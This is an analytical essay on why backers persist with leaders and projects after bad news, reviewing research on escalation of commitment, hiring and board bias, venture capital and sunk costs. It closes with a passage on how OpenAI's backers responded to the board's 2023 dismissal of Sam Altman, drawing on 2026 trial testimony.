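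A more certain endorsement is also harder to reverse. Kellogg Insight describes research in which people who had expressed more certainty seemed more hypocritical when they contradicted themselves, because the contradiction was more surprising. An investor who declared that supporting an AI company was a duty to humanity will find it harder to explain selling the shares than one who said the company would probably make money.

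John and colleagues found that audiences can also prefer people who change their minds. They told 311 people about an entrepreneur whose profit forecast had left out labour costs. Participants' agreement that he should advance in a funding competition averaged 4.95 out of 7 if he corrected the forecast and 3.45 if he insisted it was right. They thought the entrepreneur who corrected himself was more intelligent but less confident.

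Whether intelligence or confidence mattered more depended on the job. Another group chose between a candidate who had changed his position after contrary evidence and one who had not. For a job as an engineer, 73% preferred the candidate who had changed his position, but only 49% did for a job as a motivational speaker. In a further study, participants correctly predicted that backing down would make them look more intelligent but less confident.

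John and colleagues also analysed a real competition in which 84 entrepreneurs pitched to investors. Independent coders judged that 20 had backed down from something they had said. They describe these 20 as 5.87 times more likely to reach the final, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of chances. Since 22 entrepreneurs reached the final, the figure fits only one split, 11 of the 20 who backed down (55%) and 11 of the 64 who did not (17%). Those who backed down were therefore about three times as likely to reach the final.

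Even that is hard to interpret. Investors only sometimes contradicted the entrepreneurs, so some of the 64 may never have had a chance to back down. One entrepreneur who sold insoles, for example, backed down by agreeing with an investor that the company could make whole shoes. Investors may like people who take up their suggestions, or they may make more suggestions to companies they already favour.

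The studies conflict less than they appear to. The entrepreneur with the faulty forecast had made a factual error that anyone could check. In a pilot study about the death penalty, John and colleagues varied whether the question was one of fact or opinion. People who changed their answer after reading research on deterrence seemed to have better judgement than people who did not, but those who changed a personal opinion because a stranger disagreed seemed to have worse judgement.

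How an audience judges a change of mind also depends on what it needs from the speaker. Brokerage clients and investors at a competition, who want accurate forecasts, favoured people who revised their views. Dorison and colleagues' observers, who wanted a partner who would treat them fairly, favoured people who stayed the course. An AI backer who withdraws support after a warning sign could therefore gain standing with fellow investors and lose it with political allies. Much will depend on whether the audience regards the warning sign as a fact, and many warning signs about AI leaders are disputable.

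### How far to trust the study of entrepreneurs

Harvard investigated Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, for research misconduct. Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023), in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, judged it more likely than not that she had committed research misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". They concluded this on all five allegations they examined, though not unanimously on one. Gino has denied committing fraud. The allegations concerned four other papers, so the committee made no finding about this one.

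The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that six researchers later contacted 143 of Gino's co-authors to ask who had collected the data for 138 papers. They post the answers, unchecked, on a website called Many Co-Authors. All three co-authors of the paper on backing down replied, and the site lists three studies for it, none with data collected by Gino. But the published paper contains five studies, so two are unaccounted for, and a researcher who did not collect the data may still have handled them.

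John and colleagues posted their data online for others to examine. Until someone independently repeats their experiments, their results deserve less weight than those of Beshears and Milkman. Beshears and Milkman's evidence from clients' votes also suggests that some audiences dislike stubbornness.

### People who relied on the endorsement

Analysts' opinions influence share prices, and clients who trade on an outdated forecast can lose money. An endorsement of an AI company may likewise lead people to invest their savings, change jobs or support a law. Dorison and colleagues cite research by Olivola showing that people also take account of somebody else's sunk costs. Maya might therefore feel bound by the pension fund's money as well as her own.

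None of the experiments above included followers who stood to lose by trusting a speaker's endorsement, so there is little direct evidence of how such followers affect the speaker's later decisions. Maya should still consider hers. Suppose the pension fund invested $5 million because of her endorsement, and she now thinks there is an even chance that the founder lied about the robots' stop button. If she says so publicly, customers may leave and the fund may lose its money even if he told the truth, so she isn't escalating if she takes a week to check the story first.

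Waiting has risks too. People are still working beside the robots, and every month others may invest or take jobs because of what she said. The longer she waits, the more people a reversal would hurt, which gives her another excuse to wait. She can at least stop recommending the company while she investigates, and ask the reporter not to use her earlier remark again.

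## Do people who chose a leader judge that leader too kindly?

Maya has to judge the founder fairly before she withdraws or repeats her praise, even though she picked him. Researchers have studied this problem mainly among managers, company directors and venture capitalists. Their basic method is to compare people who hired or recommended someone with people who inherited the same person and record.

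Suppose Maya helps the robot company hire a head of sales, and Tom gets involved only later. Both see the same poor sales figures and grade the new executive out of 100. If Maya gives 70 and Tom gives 55, having made the choice seems to add 15 points to Maya's grade. But the gap alone doesn't show whether Maya is too kind or Tom is too harsh, perhaps because he would have hired somebody else. To find out, researchers need another comparison, such as a candidate Maya turned down or an expert who doesn't know who hired whom.

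### Favour to the chosen, harshness to the rejected

*Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes an earlier experiment by Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982), in which people played a vice-president of a retail chain. Some promoted one of three fictional candidates to run a store, while others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. All then saw data suggesting that the new manager was doing badly. Those who had made the promotion recommended larger pay rises, saw more potential in the manager and forecast higher sales and profits. Kindness could explain the larger pay rises, but a higher sales forecast doesn't benefit anyone, so these people probably did think better of the manager.

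Some of the people who inherited the choice in this experiment would have promoted somebody else. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found the same weakness in Staw's experiment.

In Schoorman's 1988 study, supervisors in a large public-sector organisation rated their real employees. Supervisors who had helped hire someone and agreed with the decision gave higher ratings than those who had taken no part. Those who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings, though this effect was weaker. So taking part did not by itself raise ratings. The supervisors may have wanted to prove themselves right, or they may have kept the opinion they held at the interview. Schoorman had no independent measure of how well the employees worked, so the hires that supervisors agreed with could have been better ones.

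Slaughter and Greguras (2008), in *Bias in Performance Ratings*, tested separately in a laboratory whether people overrate a candidate they chose and whether they underrate one they rejected. The 210 participants chose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a second session, each rated either the candidate they had chosen, the one they had rejected or a third person whose application they had never seen. They rated the chosen candidate too generously but did not rate the rejected one too harshly.

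Angelovski and colleagues added expert graders and real money. In each session, five students acted as managers, and each picked one of six applicants after reading their answers to a ten-question personality test. Each manager also received an applicant they had passed over and an employee who was there from the start. The three employees answered two open questions about a business case. The manager graded their answers from 0 to 100, and the employees shared €36 in proportion to those grades. Three outside experts graded the same answers without knowing which kind of employee had written them.

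There were four versions, with 30 managers in each. The table shows how far the managers' average grades were above or below the experts'.

| Version | Picked by the manager | Passed over by the manager | There from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager receives fixed pay | +16.0 | +6.1 | +5.1 |
| Manager's pay depends on the experts' grades | +5.2 | −2.2 | +8.9 |
| Manager does the task first | +6.3 | +3.2 | +11.8 |
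| Manager's pay depends on matching the experts | +7.3 | +2.2 | +11.0 |

With fixed pay, managers clearly favoured the person they had picked. The experts graded the chosen and passed-over employees almost equally, at 56.0 and 56.2, so managers picking better employees cannot explain this. In the other three versions the favouritism disappeared, and managers were most generous to the employee they had inherited. They were relatively harsh on the person they had passed over, but the statistical evidence for this was weak in two of the three versions.

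Angelovski and colleagues conclude that managers showed escalation bias in all four versions. Backers resemble managers grading the person they picked, and managers favoured their own pick in only one version, so that conclusion is a generous reading of the evidence about backers. This favouritism may be easy to remove, but it isn't obvious why it didn't appear in the other three versions. Only the last version gave managers a financial reason to grade accurately. In the second, the experts' grades determined the manager's pay, so a manager gained nothing by grading accurately.

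The experiment also raises a problem with using people who took no part in a choice as a comparison. In the fixed-pay version, the employees who were there from the start gave the manager's pick an average of 67 and the passed-over employee 53. They had chosen neither, but they knew whom their manager wanted. The same pattern appeared in two other versions, but not in the one that paid managers for accuracy. If newcomers to a company defer to the people who appointed its leader, their agreement is weak evidence that the leader is good.

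### How the bias might arise, and studies that did not find it

Bazerman and colleagues suggested three ways in which an earlier choice might raise a rating. Evaluators might look more at the good news, give it more weight, or see the bad news clearly but not want to contradict themselves in public. Kramer and Maas (2020), in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation*, tested the first by tracking people's eyes as they read an employee's performance report. People who had recommended the employee's promotion gave higher ratings than people who had advised against it, but both groups spent the same share of their attention on the favourable measures. People who looked longer at those measures also did not tend to give higher ratings. This fits what Schultze and colleagues found about people who had started a failing project. Everyone in the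 eye-tracking study had advised for or against the promotion, so the difference in ratings could arise because supporters were too kind, opponents were too harsh, or both.

Other researchers have found little or no such bias. In a master's thesis, *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Managerial Decision Making*, Morrison (2013) ran a hiring simulation with 170 people, and the results mostly did not support her predictions. In *The Moderating Role of Interpersonal Affect*, Siqueira and Lucena (2022) asked 200 Brazilian academics and professionals to rate a shop manager who had met half of his targets. Two groups, told that they had strongly recommended him for the job, gave him average ratings of 63 and 65. A third group, told that somebody else had promoted him, gave him 57. The differences were not statistically significant, but the ratings varied so much that the study could reliably detect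 only a gap of about 14 points or more, so it is poor evidence against a smaller bias.

More encouragingly, recommending the manager in the same experiment evidently did not stop people from turning against him when they learned something bad about his character. One of the two groups that had recommended him learned that his colleagues found him arrogant and rude, and the other learned that they found him pleasant and helpful. Asked how likely they were to promote him again, from 0 to 100, the first group averaged 30 and the second 67. People who had no part in recommending him and heard nothing about his character averaged 57. However, the two groups had only read that they recommended him, which is much easier to disown than a real appointment.

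### Directors who hired the chief executive

Zorn, DeGhetto and colleagues (2020) provide the closest evidence on company leaders in *The impact of hiring directors' choice-supportive bias and escalation of commitment*. They call directors who were on the board when it appointed the current chief executive "hiring directors". They expected these directors to show choice-supportive bias, an unwitting tendency to remember the good points of something one chose and play down the bad ones. The researchers predicted that if the company then did badly, this bias would lead hiring directors to pay the chief executive more and hesitate to dismiss him.

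Data gathered directly from 73 directors indicated that they favoured chief executives they had helped to hire. Records from the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, showed that after poor performance, boards with more directors who had helped to hire the chief executive gave him larger pay increases and were less likely to dismiss him. Both tendencies were weaker on boards with more experienced directors.

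A director quoted at the start of the paper gives a different reason for hesitating: board members don't want to look as if "they chose the wrong horse". A director could have this worry about reputation without misjudging the chief executive. The records of pay and dismissals don't show whether this worry or an overly favourable memory explains the hesitation, although the data from the 73 directors suggest that their opinions are too high.

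Directors who hired the chief executive may also have good reasons for patience. They know what the board asked him to do. If they hired him to close unprofitable factories, two years of losses may be part of the plan, and a pay rise may stop him from leaving halfway through. Timing also complicates the comparison, because a new chief executive usually faces a board full of people who hired him, and a sensible board gives a new appointee time. The evidence for bias is strongest where directors are more patient with a chief executive they chose than with one they didn't choose who has had the same time in the job and the same instructions.

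Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, report findings that are hard to reconcile with these results. They measured the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, on the theory that such directors feel loyal to him. As that share rose, the chief executive's dismissal depended less on performance, and his pay went up without becoming much more dependent on performance.

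Six directors on a hypothetical board of ten hired the chief executive. One of the six retires and a new director takes the seat. The board now has five hiring directors, so by Zorn and colleagues' results it should become tougher. But the share of directors who joined after the chief executive has risen from 40% to 50%, so by Coles and colleagues' results the board should become softer.

Zorn and colleagues argue that directors who join later may owe chief executives less than they used to, because the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules greatly reduced the formal role of American chief executives in choosing directors. Consistent with this, Ervine (2026) reports in *Refreshed Boards Pay-for-Performance* that boards that regularly replace their directors are more likely to replace an underperforming chief executive. But companies don't refresh their boards at random.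 Shareholders who are already unhappy with a chief executive may demand new directors so that they will remove him.

Ellis, Guo and Mobbs (2020) found some support for the finding on experience in *How Does Forced-CEO-Turnover Experience Affect Directors?*. Independent directors who had been through the forced departure of one chief executive were more willing to dismiss the chief executive of another underperforming company. Boivie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do boards learn to hire?* that this does not show that such directors have learned to choose better leaders.

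Directors also have a selfish reason to keep a failing chief executive. According to Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025), researchers in Switzerland found that directors involved in forcing out a chief executive were more likely to leave the market for board seats altogether. Those who stayed typically lost seats within five years, mostly at the company concerned. Any director faces this risk, whether or not they hired the chief executive. It can explain why boards in general are slow to act, but it explains why directors who hired the chief executive are even slower only if a dismissal hurts those directors more.

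The effect of being involved in a hire varies. Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership* describes research by Langan, who found that boards were much less likely to remove a struggling chief executive early if he had followed an interim one. Boards may be reluctant to start another search so soon, or they may blame his trouble on the disruption before he arrived. A board could keep a leader for either reason without overrating him.

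### Venture capitalists and the next payment

Venture capitalists choose founders and then decide, usually several times, whether to give them another round of funding. This looks like an ideal setting for ending support early, because each round is a new decision by a professional who profits from getting it right.

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, found that venture capitalists avoid ending unsuccessful investments. Over successive funding rounds, expected returns fell, but firms became less likely to end an investment for poor performance. Part of this could be sensible. Firms drop the weakest companies first, so they should need to drop the remaining ones less often, and a late round can earn a lower return than an early one and still be worth making. But firms with a sound process should not find it harder to refuse the next payment as its prospects get worse.

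Guler attributes the pattern partly to politics within the firm, including partners' wish to look good to colleagues and their reluctance to admit defeat. Maya's partners may suspect that her robot company is finished but approve her request anyway, because next month they will need her vote for a struggling company of their own. The firm can therefore escalate without anyone being deceived about the robot company, when each partner is protecting their own reputation or investments.

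Venture capitalists often invest together in a group, called a syndicate, which could make them either more or less likely to keep funding a founder. A co-investor who never met the founder may refuse to put in more money and force the others to reconsider. However, a fund that withdraws makes it harder for the company to raise money, which lowers the value of the other members' shares. An investor who expects to invest with the same people again may therefore pay to keep their goodwill, in which case the payment would be weak evidence of that investor's opinion of the founder.

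In *Escalation of commitment in venture capital decision making*, Devigne, Manigart and Wright (2016) compared investors by their distance from the company. They followed 1,060 investments in 684 European technology companies until the investors left. Domestic investors strongly tended to stay with failing companies. Foreign investors ended their failing investments efficiently, even when they invested through a local branch.

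Domestic and foreign investors had both chosen the companies they invested in, so having made the choice cannot explain the difference. Devigne and colleagues point instead to closeness. Foreign investors were less involved with the people running the company, had weaker ties to the local business community and had less access to "soft" information, meaning impressions and conversations rather than figures. Local branches also had formal safeguards against escalation. Devigne and colleagues think soft information more often kept domestic investors in too long than gave them good reason to stay by revealing strengths the figures had missed. They suggest that domestic investors copy the foreign ones.

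A founder whose product needs ten years, however, may be right to want a backer who is slow to give up. In LSE's *Cross-border venture capitalists are less patient with under-performers*, Devigne and colleagues warn founders that foreign investors are quicker to leave when a company disappoints, and advise them to choose investors who match their needs.

### Founders whom the directors did not hire

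Most directors of a founder-led company arrive after the founder, so the board may have no members who hired him. By Zorn and colleagues' reasoning, that should remove one source of bias. But if the founder has been chief executive from the start, Coles and colleagues' measure counts every later director as having joined under him, which suggests weak oversight. Those directors can differ, since an investor who demanded a board seat in return for $10 million owes the founder much less than a friend he invited. Neither study settles the question, because both concern ordinary companies more than founders.

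That investor, however, chose the founder when she decided to fund him. She is like the manager who grades the person she picked, and the evidence on venture capital applies to her more directly than the evidence on hiring directors. The same goes for someone who left a secure job to work for a founder they admired. The European results suggest that the investor is more likely to judge the founder too kindly if she also becomes his friend and depends on the same small circle of investors and engineers.

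The findings on dismissal apply poorly to founders who control the votes. A board that cannot remove a founder may think very little of him, so his staying in the job is no evidence that the directors judge him too kindly. Some boards can dismiss a founder, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman in 2023, though he was back within days. Where directors lack that power, it makes more sense to look at choices they can still make, such as whether they approve his pay, praise him in public or stay on the board.

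The rating experiments apply somewhat better here, because people can rate a leader they have no power to dismiss. But nearly all the bad news in this research concerned results. A director who hired a chief executive may forgive two years of falling profits and still be furious to learn that he lied to her, perhaps more furious than a colleague who never vouched for him. The Brazilian participants turned against a rude manager they had recommended, which is a small sign that judgements of character may follow a different pattern.

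A founder can also become a leader the board has chosen. Jensen Huang had led Nvidia since its early days, so most of its directors had not chosen him. But after resigning in November 2026 he returned as chief executive, and any directors who supported his return will have their own choice to defend if more bad news arrives.

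## When is standing by a leader or project reasonable?

A director with an earlier choice to defend may still be right to defend it, even after more bad news. Whether a backer should continue depends on what continuing and stopping are worth from now on. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of success, c the further cost and S the value of stopping, such as the price the backer could get for her shares today. She should continue if

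pV − c > S

Past spending is missing from the formula because it is the same whatever she does.

Suppose Maya's robot company has grown. Success would now be worth $100 million to her firm, getting there would cost another $20 million, and a rival offers $30 million for the firm's shares. If the chance of success is 0.6, continuing is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20, or $40 million, and she should refuse the offer. If the chance is 0.4, continuing is worth $20 million and she should sell. The break-even chance is 0.5. Two careful people who estimate the chance at 0.55 and 0.45 will therefore disagree about selling, and the one who wants to stay isn't necessarily escalating.

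### Whose costs count?

Selling may also embarrass Maya. Suppose she values the firm's money as her own but would pay $15 million to avoid the damage to her reputation. Selling is then worth only $15 million to her, so she keeps the shares even when the chance of success is 0.4. She has judged both the odds and her own interests correctly. Her partners, who don't share her embarrassment, are $10 million worse off.

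Suppose the chance of success is again 0.6, but the robots will on average cause $25 million in injuries, of which the firm will pay $2 million. Continuing is still profitable for the firm, but it isn't worthwhile once the harm to the injured workers is also counted.

| Situation (in $ millions) | Continuing | Stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 chance of success | 40 | 30 | Continue |
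| 0.4 chance of success | 20 | 30 | Stop |
| 0.4 chance, and stopping costs the backer 15 in reputation | 20 | 15 | Continue |
| 0.6 chance, counting only the backer's 2 of the harm | 38 | 30 | Continue |
| 0.6 chance, counting all 25 of the harm | 15 | 30 | Stop |

An expected harm of $25 million could mean frequent injuries or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $25 billion disaster. With a disaster, the decision depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, so a backer can get the answer she wants by choosing a low estimate. Better evidence about the danger won't change the decision of an investor who openly gives catastrophe no weight, but having to pay more than $10 million of the expected harm himself would.

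### How far should a complaint lower trust?

The chance of success often depends on whether the leader is honest. Say Maya starts with a 5% probability that the founder is untrustworthy, or odds of 1 to 19. An engineer then accuses him of lying about the stop button. Suppose 40% of untrustworthy founders would face such an accusation, but only 10% of honest ones would. The accusation is then four times as likely if he is untrustworthy, so Maya uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, and multiplies her odds by four. This gives 4 to 19, or about 17%. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46%.

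Suppose the company has a 0.6 chance of success under an honest founder and a 0.2 chance under an untrustworthy one. After the first report, the chance of success is about 0.53, so continuing is worth $33 million and Maya should still refuse the rival's $30 million. After the second, the chance is about 0.42 and continuing is worth $22 million, so she should sell, even though the founder is still more likely to be honest than not.

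Maya will miss that point if she dismisses the reports one at a time. After the first, she correctly tells herself that the founder is probably honest, but she then puts the complaint out of her mind and her estimate goes back to 5%. The second report raises it only to 17%, and she dismisses that report for the same reason. She could do this ten times, with a sensible-sounding argument each time, and still be at 5%.

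Counting reports that share a source as separate evidence leads to the opposite error. If two newspapers interviewed the same engineer, the second article adds almost nothing, and the right figure is still about 17%. Someone who counted each article separately would arrive at 46%, or 77% after a third. Reports from former colleagues who have discussed their complaints with each other add more than a repeated report but less than an independent one. The factor of four is also a judgement. It should be lower if the founder has dismissed many people, because he will attract complaints even if he is honest, and higher if the person complaining had much to lose.

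### Persistence that protects a reputation

Several economists have argued that a rational manager may keep a failing project going. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, explained this by reputation and unequal information. Suppose Maya manages a robot project and only she knows that its trials went badly. If she sells the project, outsiders will guess that she chose badly, but if she keeps it, they learn nothing. Once everybody knows about the trials, she loses this reason to keep it. In later experiments, Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, found that unequal information played a key role in when people escalated.

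A manager's wish to look like a fast learner can have a similar effect. In Prendergast and Stole's model (*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, 1996), the manager at first exaggerates his information, because bold moves make him seem well informed. Later, a bold move suggests that his previous ones were mistakes, so he becomes unwilling to change his investments when he learns something new. An investor known for a dramatic early bet on an AI company would be in the same position.

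Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, showed that a reversal can be a sign of ability. Suppose a smart adviser's information is right 70% of the time at first and 90% later, and a mediocre adviser's is right 50% and then 60% of the time. If both report honestly, the smart one will contradict himself 34% of the time and the mediocre one 50%, so a change of mind suggests mediocrity. This gives the mediocre adviser a reason to repeat his first answer when his later information contradicts it. If he hides more than about a third of these conflicts, he will change his mind less often than the smart one. In Li's model, this can happen when the smart adviser's information improves faster and a lot depends on being accurate. If the mediocre adviser's information improves faster, both repeat their first answers and the second report is useless.

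Halac and Kremer (2018), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, reached a bleaker result for projects such as bank loans, where managers learn mainly from bad news. In their model, a manager quits if bad news comes early. Outsiders expect this, so the longer he continues, the better they think of the project and the more embarrassing it becomes to quit. After a certain date, he will continue even if he privately learns that the project will lose money. That date comes sooner if outsiders start with high hopes. Much of the evidence about AI's dangers also arrives as bad news after a quiet period, so enthusiasm about the technology could make it harder for backers to leave. But outsiders can see much more of a large AI company than they can in the model, where they see only whether the manager continues.

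These models explain how a person can benefit from persisting, but they don't show that persisting is good for partners, customers or the public. In Halac and Kremer's model, the manager knowingly runs the project at a loss.

### Ambiguous results and the information in past spending

Michael Bowen offered a different defense of people who persist. In *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, Bowen (1987) treated decisions that others had called errors as dilemmas, because the results people have to act on are often unclear. His *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes* discusses the argument that analysts may judge decisions irrational because of their own assumptions. For instance, an analyst who knows that a company eventually failed may see a clear warning in sales figures that looked mixed at the time.

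The software-marketing experiment described earlier (Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger, 1999) tested and supported Bowen's theory. Only people whose early results had been ambiguous raised their spending after bad news. Early ambiguity can justify waiting longer before giving up, but it is harder to see how it justifies spending more. A backer can also keep the results ambiguous by never saying what would count as failure.

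McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that reacting to past costs is often rational because those costs carry information, affect reputations or use up money and time. If Maya has spent her whole fund on robots, she cannot start again with drones, so stopping is worth less to her. Two years of spending may also have brought the robot close to completion. But the formula already includes these effects in p, V, c and S, so someone who knew those four numbers would learn nothing more from the amount already spent. Past spending can also be evidence against the project, since heavy spending with little progress suggests that the work is harder than anyone thought.

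Past spending may also be a reason to continue when people have forgotten why they started. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) theorize that because people have limited memories, a large sum already spent can remind them that they had good reasons to begin. The argument is weaker for an investment firm that kept a memo of its reasons, because its partners can reread the memo and check whether those reasons still hold.

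In a paper described by the business school IESE, Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue that people who had no clear preference when they made a choice can rationally stick with it, because doing so keeps their choices consistent. If Maya couldn't decide between two robot companies and chose one almost at random, it makes little sense for her to keep switching between them. But if one of them loses its customers, the two are no longer evenly matched.

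### Keeping other people's sacrifices from being wasted

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the Thomas Kelly who investigated the flood prophecy) made a more radical case in 2004. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his argument that people may reasonably want others' sacrifices not to have been in vain. If engineers gave up secure jobs to build the robot and have since left, Maya can decide whether their work comes to anything. She would, in Kelly's word, "redeem" their efforts by finishing the robot.

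Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Sunk Costs*, found the idea of redeeming past actions interesting but wanted a fuller account of which ones deserve it. His counterexample is a baseball team that kept playing a man on a $5 million salary long after he had shown he would not justify it. Weatherson was also unimpressed by the argument that a reputation for honouring sunk costs can be strategically useful. He compared this strategy to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken, which works until circumstances change.

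Antti Kauppinen accepts part of Kelly's view but limits it. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, he argues that a past investment is a true sunk cost only if the person can no longer do anything that would make a noteworthy difference to its value. Sitting through a dull concert doesn't make the ticket a better purchase, but finishing a worthwhile project may give meaning to the years of effort already put into it.

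That meaning usually depends on success, so the backer has to include it in V and multiply it by p. At a 0.4 chance of success, redeeming the engineers' work would have to be worth more than $25 million to Maya for continuing to be better than the rival's offer. If the robot fails anyway, she will have made a sacrifice of her own without redeeming theirs. Past effort can also be a reason to leave. Kauppinen imagines a biologist who spent nine years campaigning against a company's product and would undo her own achievement by taking a job there. A researcher who joined an AI company to make the technology safer similarly has a reason to resign if the company abandons that aim, and her years of work strengthen that reason.

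Ryan Doody defends even the wish to save face in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*. He argues that people depend on others wanting to cooperate with them, so they reasonably want their life stories to be flattering but believable. Going to an opera one no longer wants to see can hide a bad purchase, whereas nobody feels tempted to wear a rented raincoat on a sunny day, because doing so would hide nothing. Doody adds that other considerations can outweigh this wish. They surely do when a backer's flattering story leads a pension fund to invest more in the company, because the fund's money then goes toward protecting the backer's reputation.

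### Telling escalation from its rivals

A backer who stays after bad news may be escalating their commitment, may have judged well, or may be protecting a reputation or profiting at others' expense. The evidence should differ between these cases, although a backer may have more than one motive.

| Explanation | Uncommitted people with the same facts | The backer's standards after the news | What would make the backer stop |
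|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Rate the prospects lower | Become looser for this leader | Something vague, or more extreme each time |
| Sound judgement | Mostly agree with the backer | Stay the same, or change for everyone | Evidence the backer can name |
| Reputation | Rate them about as the backer privately does | Change in public only | A way to leave without embarrassment |
| Harm falls on others | May agree about the danger | Stay the same | Having to pay for the harm |

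Comparing committed with uncommitted people is hard to do well. Companies are more likely to sell a business after the chief executive who bought it has left, but the successor may know more, or the board may want a new strategy. Guenzel's *In Too Deep* avoids this problem by studying takeovers in which the buyer paid with a fixed number of its own shares. If a buyer promises a million shares worth $100 each, and a rising market lifts them to $108 before the deal closes, the purchase costs $8 million more for reasons unrelated to the business. A market-driven rise of roughly that size lowered by 8–9% the rate at which buyers later sold the business.

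The effect shrank by 30–50% once the chief executive who had made the deal left, so changing leaders only partly frees a company from an old commitment. Guenzel found no evidence that younger chief executives, who have longer careers to protect, drove the effect, which makes a purely reputational explanation less likely.

Researchers can't randomly vary how much people have invested in an AI leader. The closest substitute for such an experiment is to show the same evidence to people who thought well of the leader but had no part in choosing or funding that leader. Their earlier good opinion matters because Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that earlier preferences could explain the whole effect of responsibility on escalation. They should also give their opinion before hearing the backer's, since the newcomers in the grading experiment seemed to defer to their manager's choice.

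A backer's current position can also be compared with what they said earlier. Suppose Maya said in January that losing two trial customers would show that the robot didn't work. If she loses them in June and then says that trials never prove much, she has changed her standard in a way that suits her. She may have learned something real about trials, so the change does not prove escalation. It is more suspicious if she still holds a rival's failed trials against it, or if she would have celebrated if her own trials had gone well.

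It also helps to ask Maya what evidence would change her mind about the founder. If she can name only a criminal conviction, she may not change her mind until years after the harm. If she takes every complaint as a sign of his high standards, a year without complaints should worry her. If that would reassure her too, her confidence in him doesn't depend on the complaints.

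## How did OpenAI's backers respond to the charges against Sam Altman?

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him gave up their seats. During those five days, investors, friends and hundreds of employees took his side, though few of them can have seen the evidence against him. Several of the people involved explained their actions under oath in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California. They were describing events two and a half years old, and many had money or a reputation at stake, but they faced cross-examination.

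### The charges and Altman's answers

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist and a board member, wrote the case for removing Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he testified that he had told the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, about his concerns and that they had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever and the three directors then voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, Piedmont Exedra reported.

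Toner testified that the board had "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that he undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

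Altman told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he said "I was not trying to deceive the board," spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had handled his removal. He had been a little more apologetic in a January 2025 blog post, where he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included" and wished he had done some things differently, though he did not say which.

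The public heard almost none of this in November 2023, when the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning of Altman's dismissal and testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

Backers who never received the memo can't have ignored its evidence, but the board's vote to dismiss Altman was itself a warning sign. Directors seldom dismiss the head of a booming company without reason, and one of these directors had helped found OpenAI. How much the vote should have lowered a backer's trust in Altman depends on what that backer thought of the directors, and several backers thought very little of them.

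### Microsoft's job offer

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, including $10 billion in 2023. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the investment. By Saturday, the day after the dismissal, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for Altman and anyone who followed him, according to court documents reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft offered jobs to every OpenAI employee.

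Nadella gave a commercial reason for offering to hire Altman and his colleagues. He was afraid that they would start their own company or go to Google or Musk's xAI, and he "wanted to hang on to the band", as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quoted him. This counts against escalation of commitment because, if Nadella was right, rivals with no earlier investment in OpenAI to defend would have hired the same people.

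He had also questioned the investment before. In 2022 he complained to his deputies that Microsoft "will lose 4 bil next year!!!" on OpenAI and wrote that spending so much without "control of destiny" made no sense. He demanded access to OpenAI's know-how in return for further money. He was bargaining for better terms as costs rose, so he wasn't throwing good money after bad, or at least not blindly. By November 2023 Microsoft had rights to the technology, so it would have kept much of what it had paid for even if OpenAI had collapsed.

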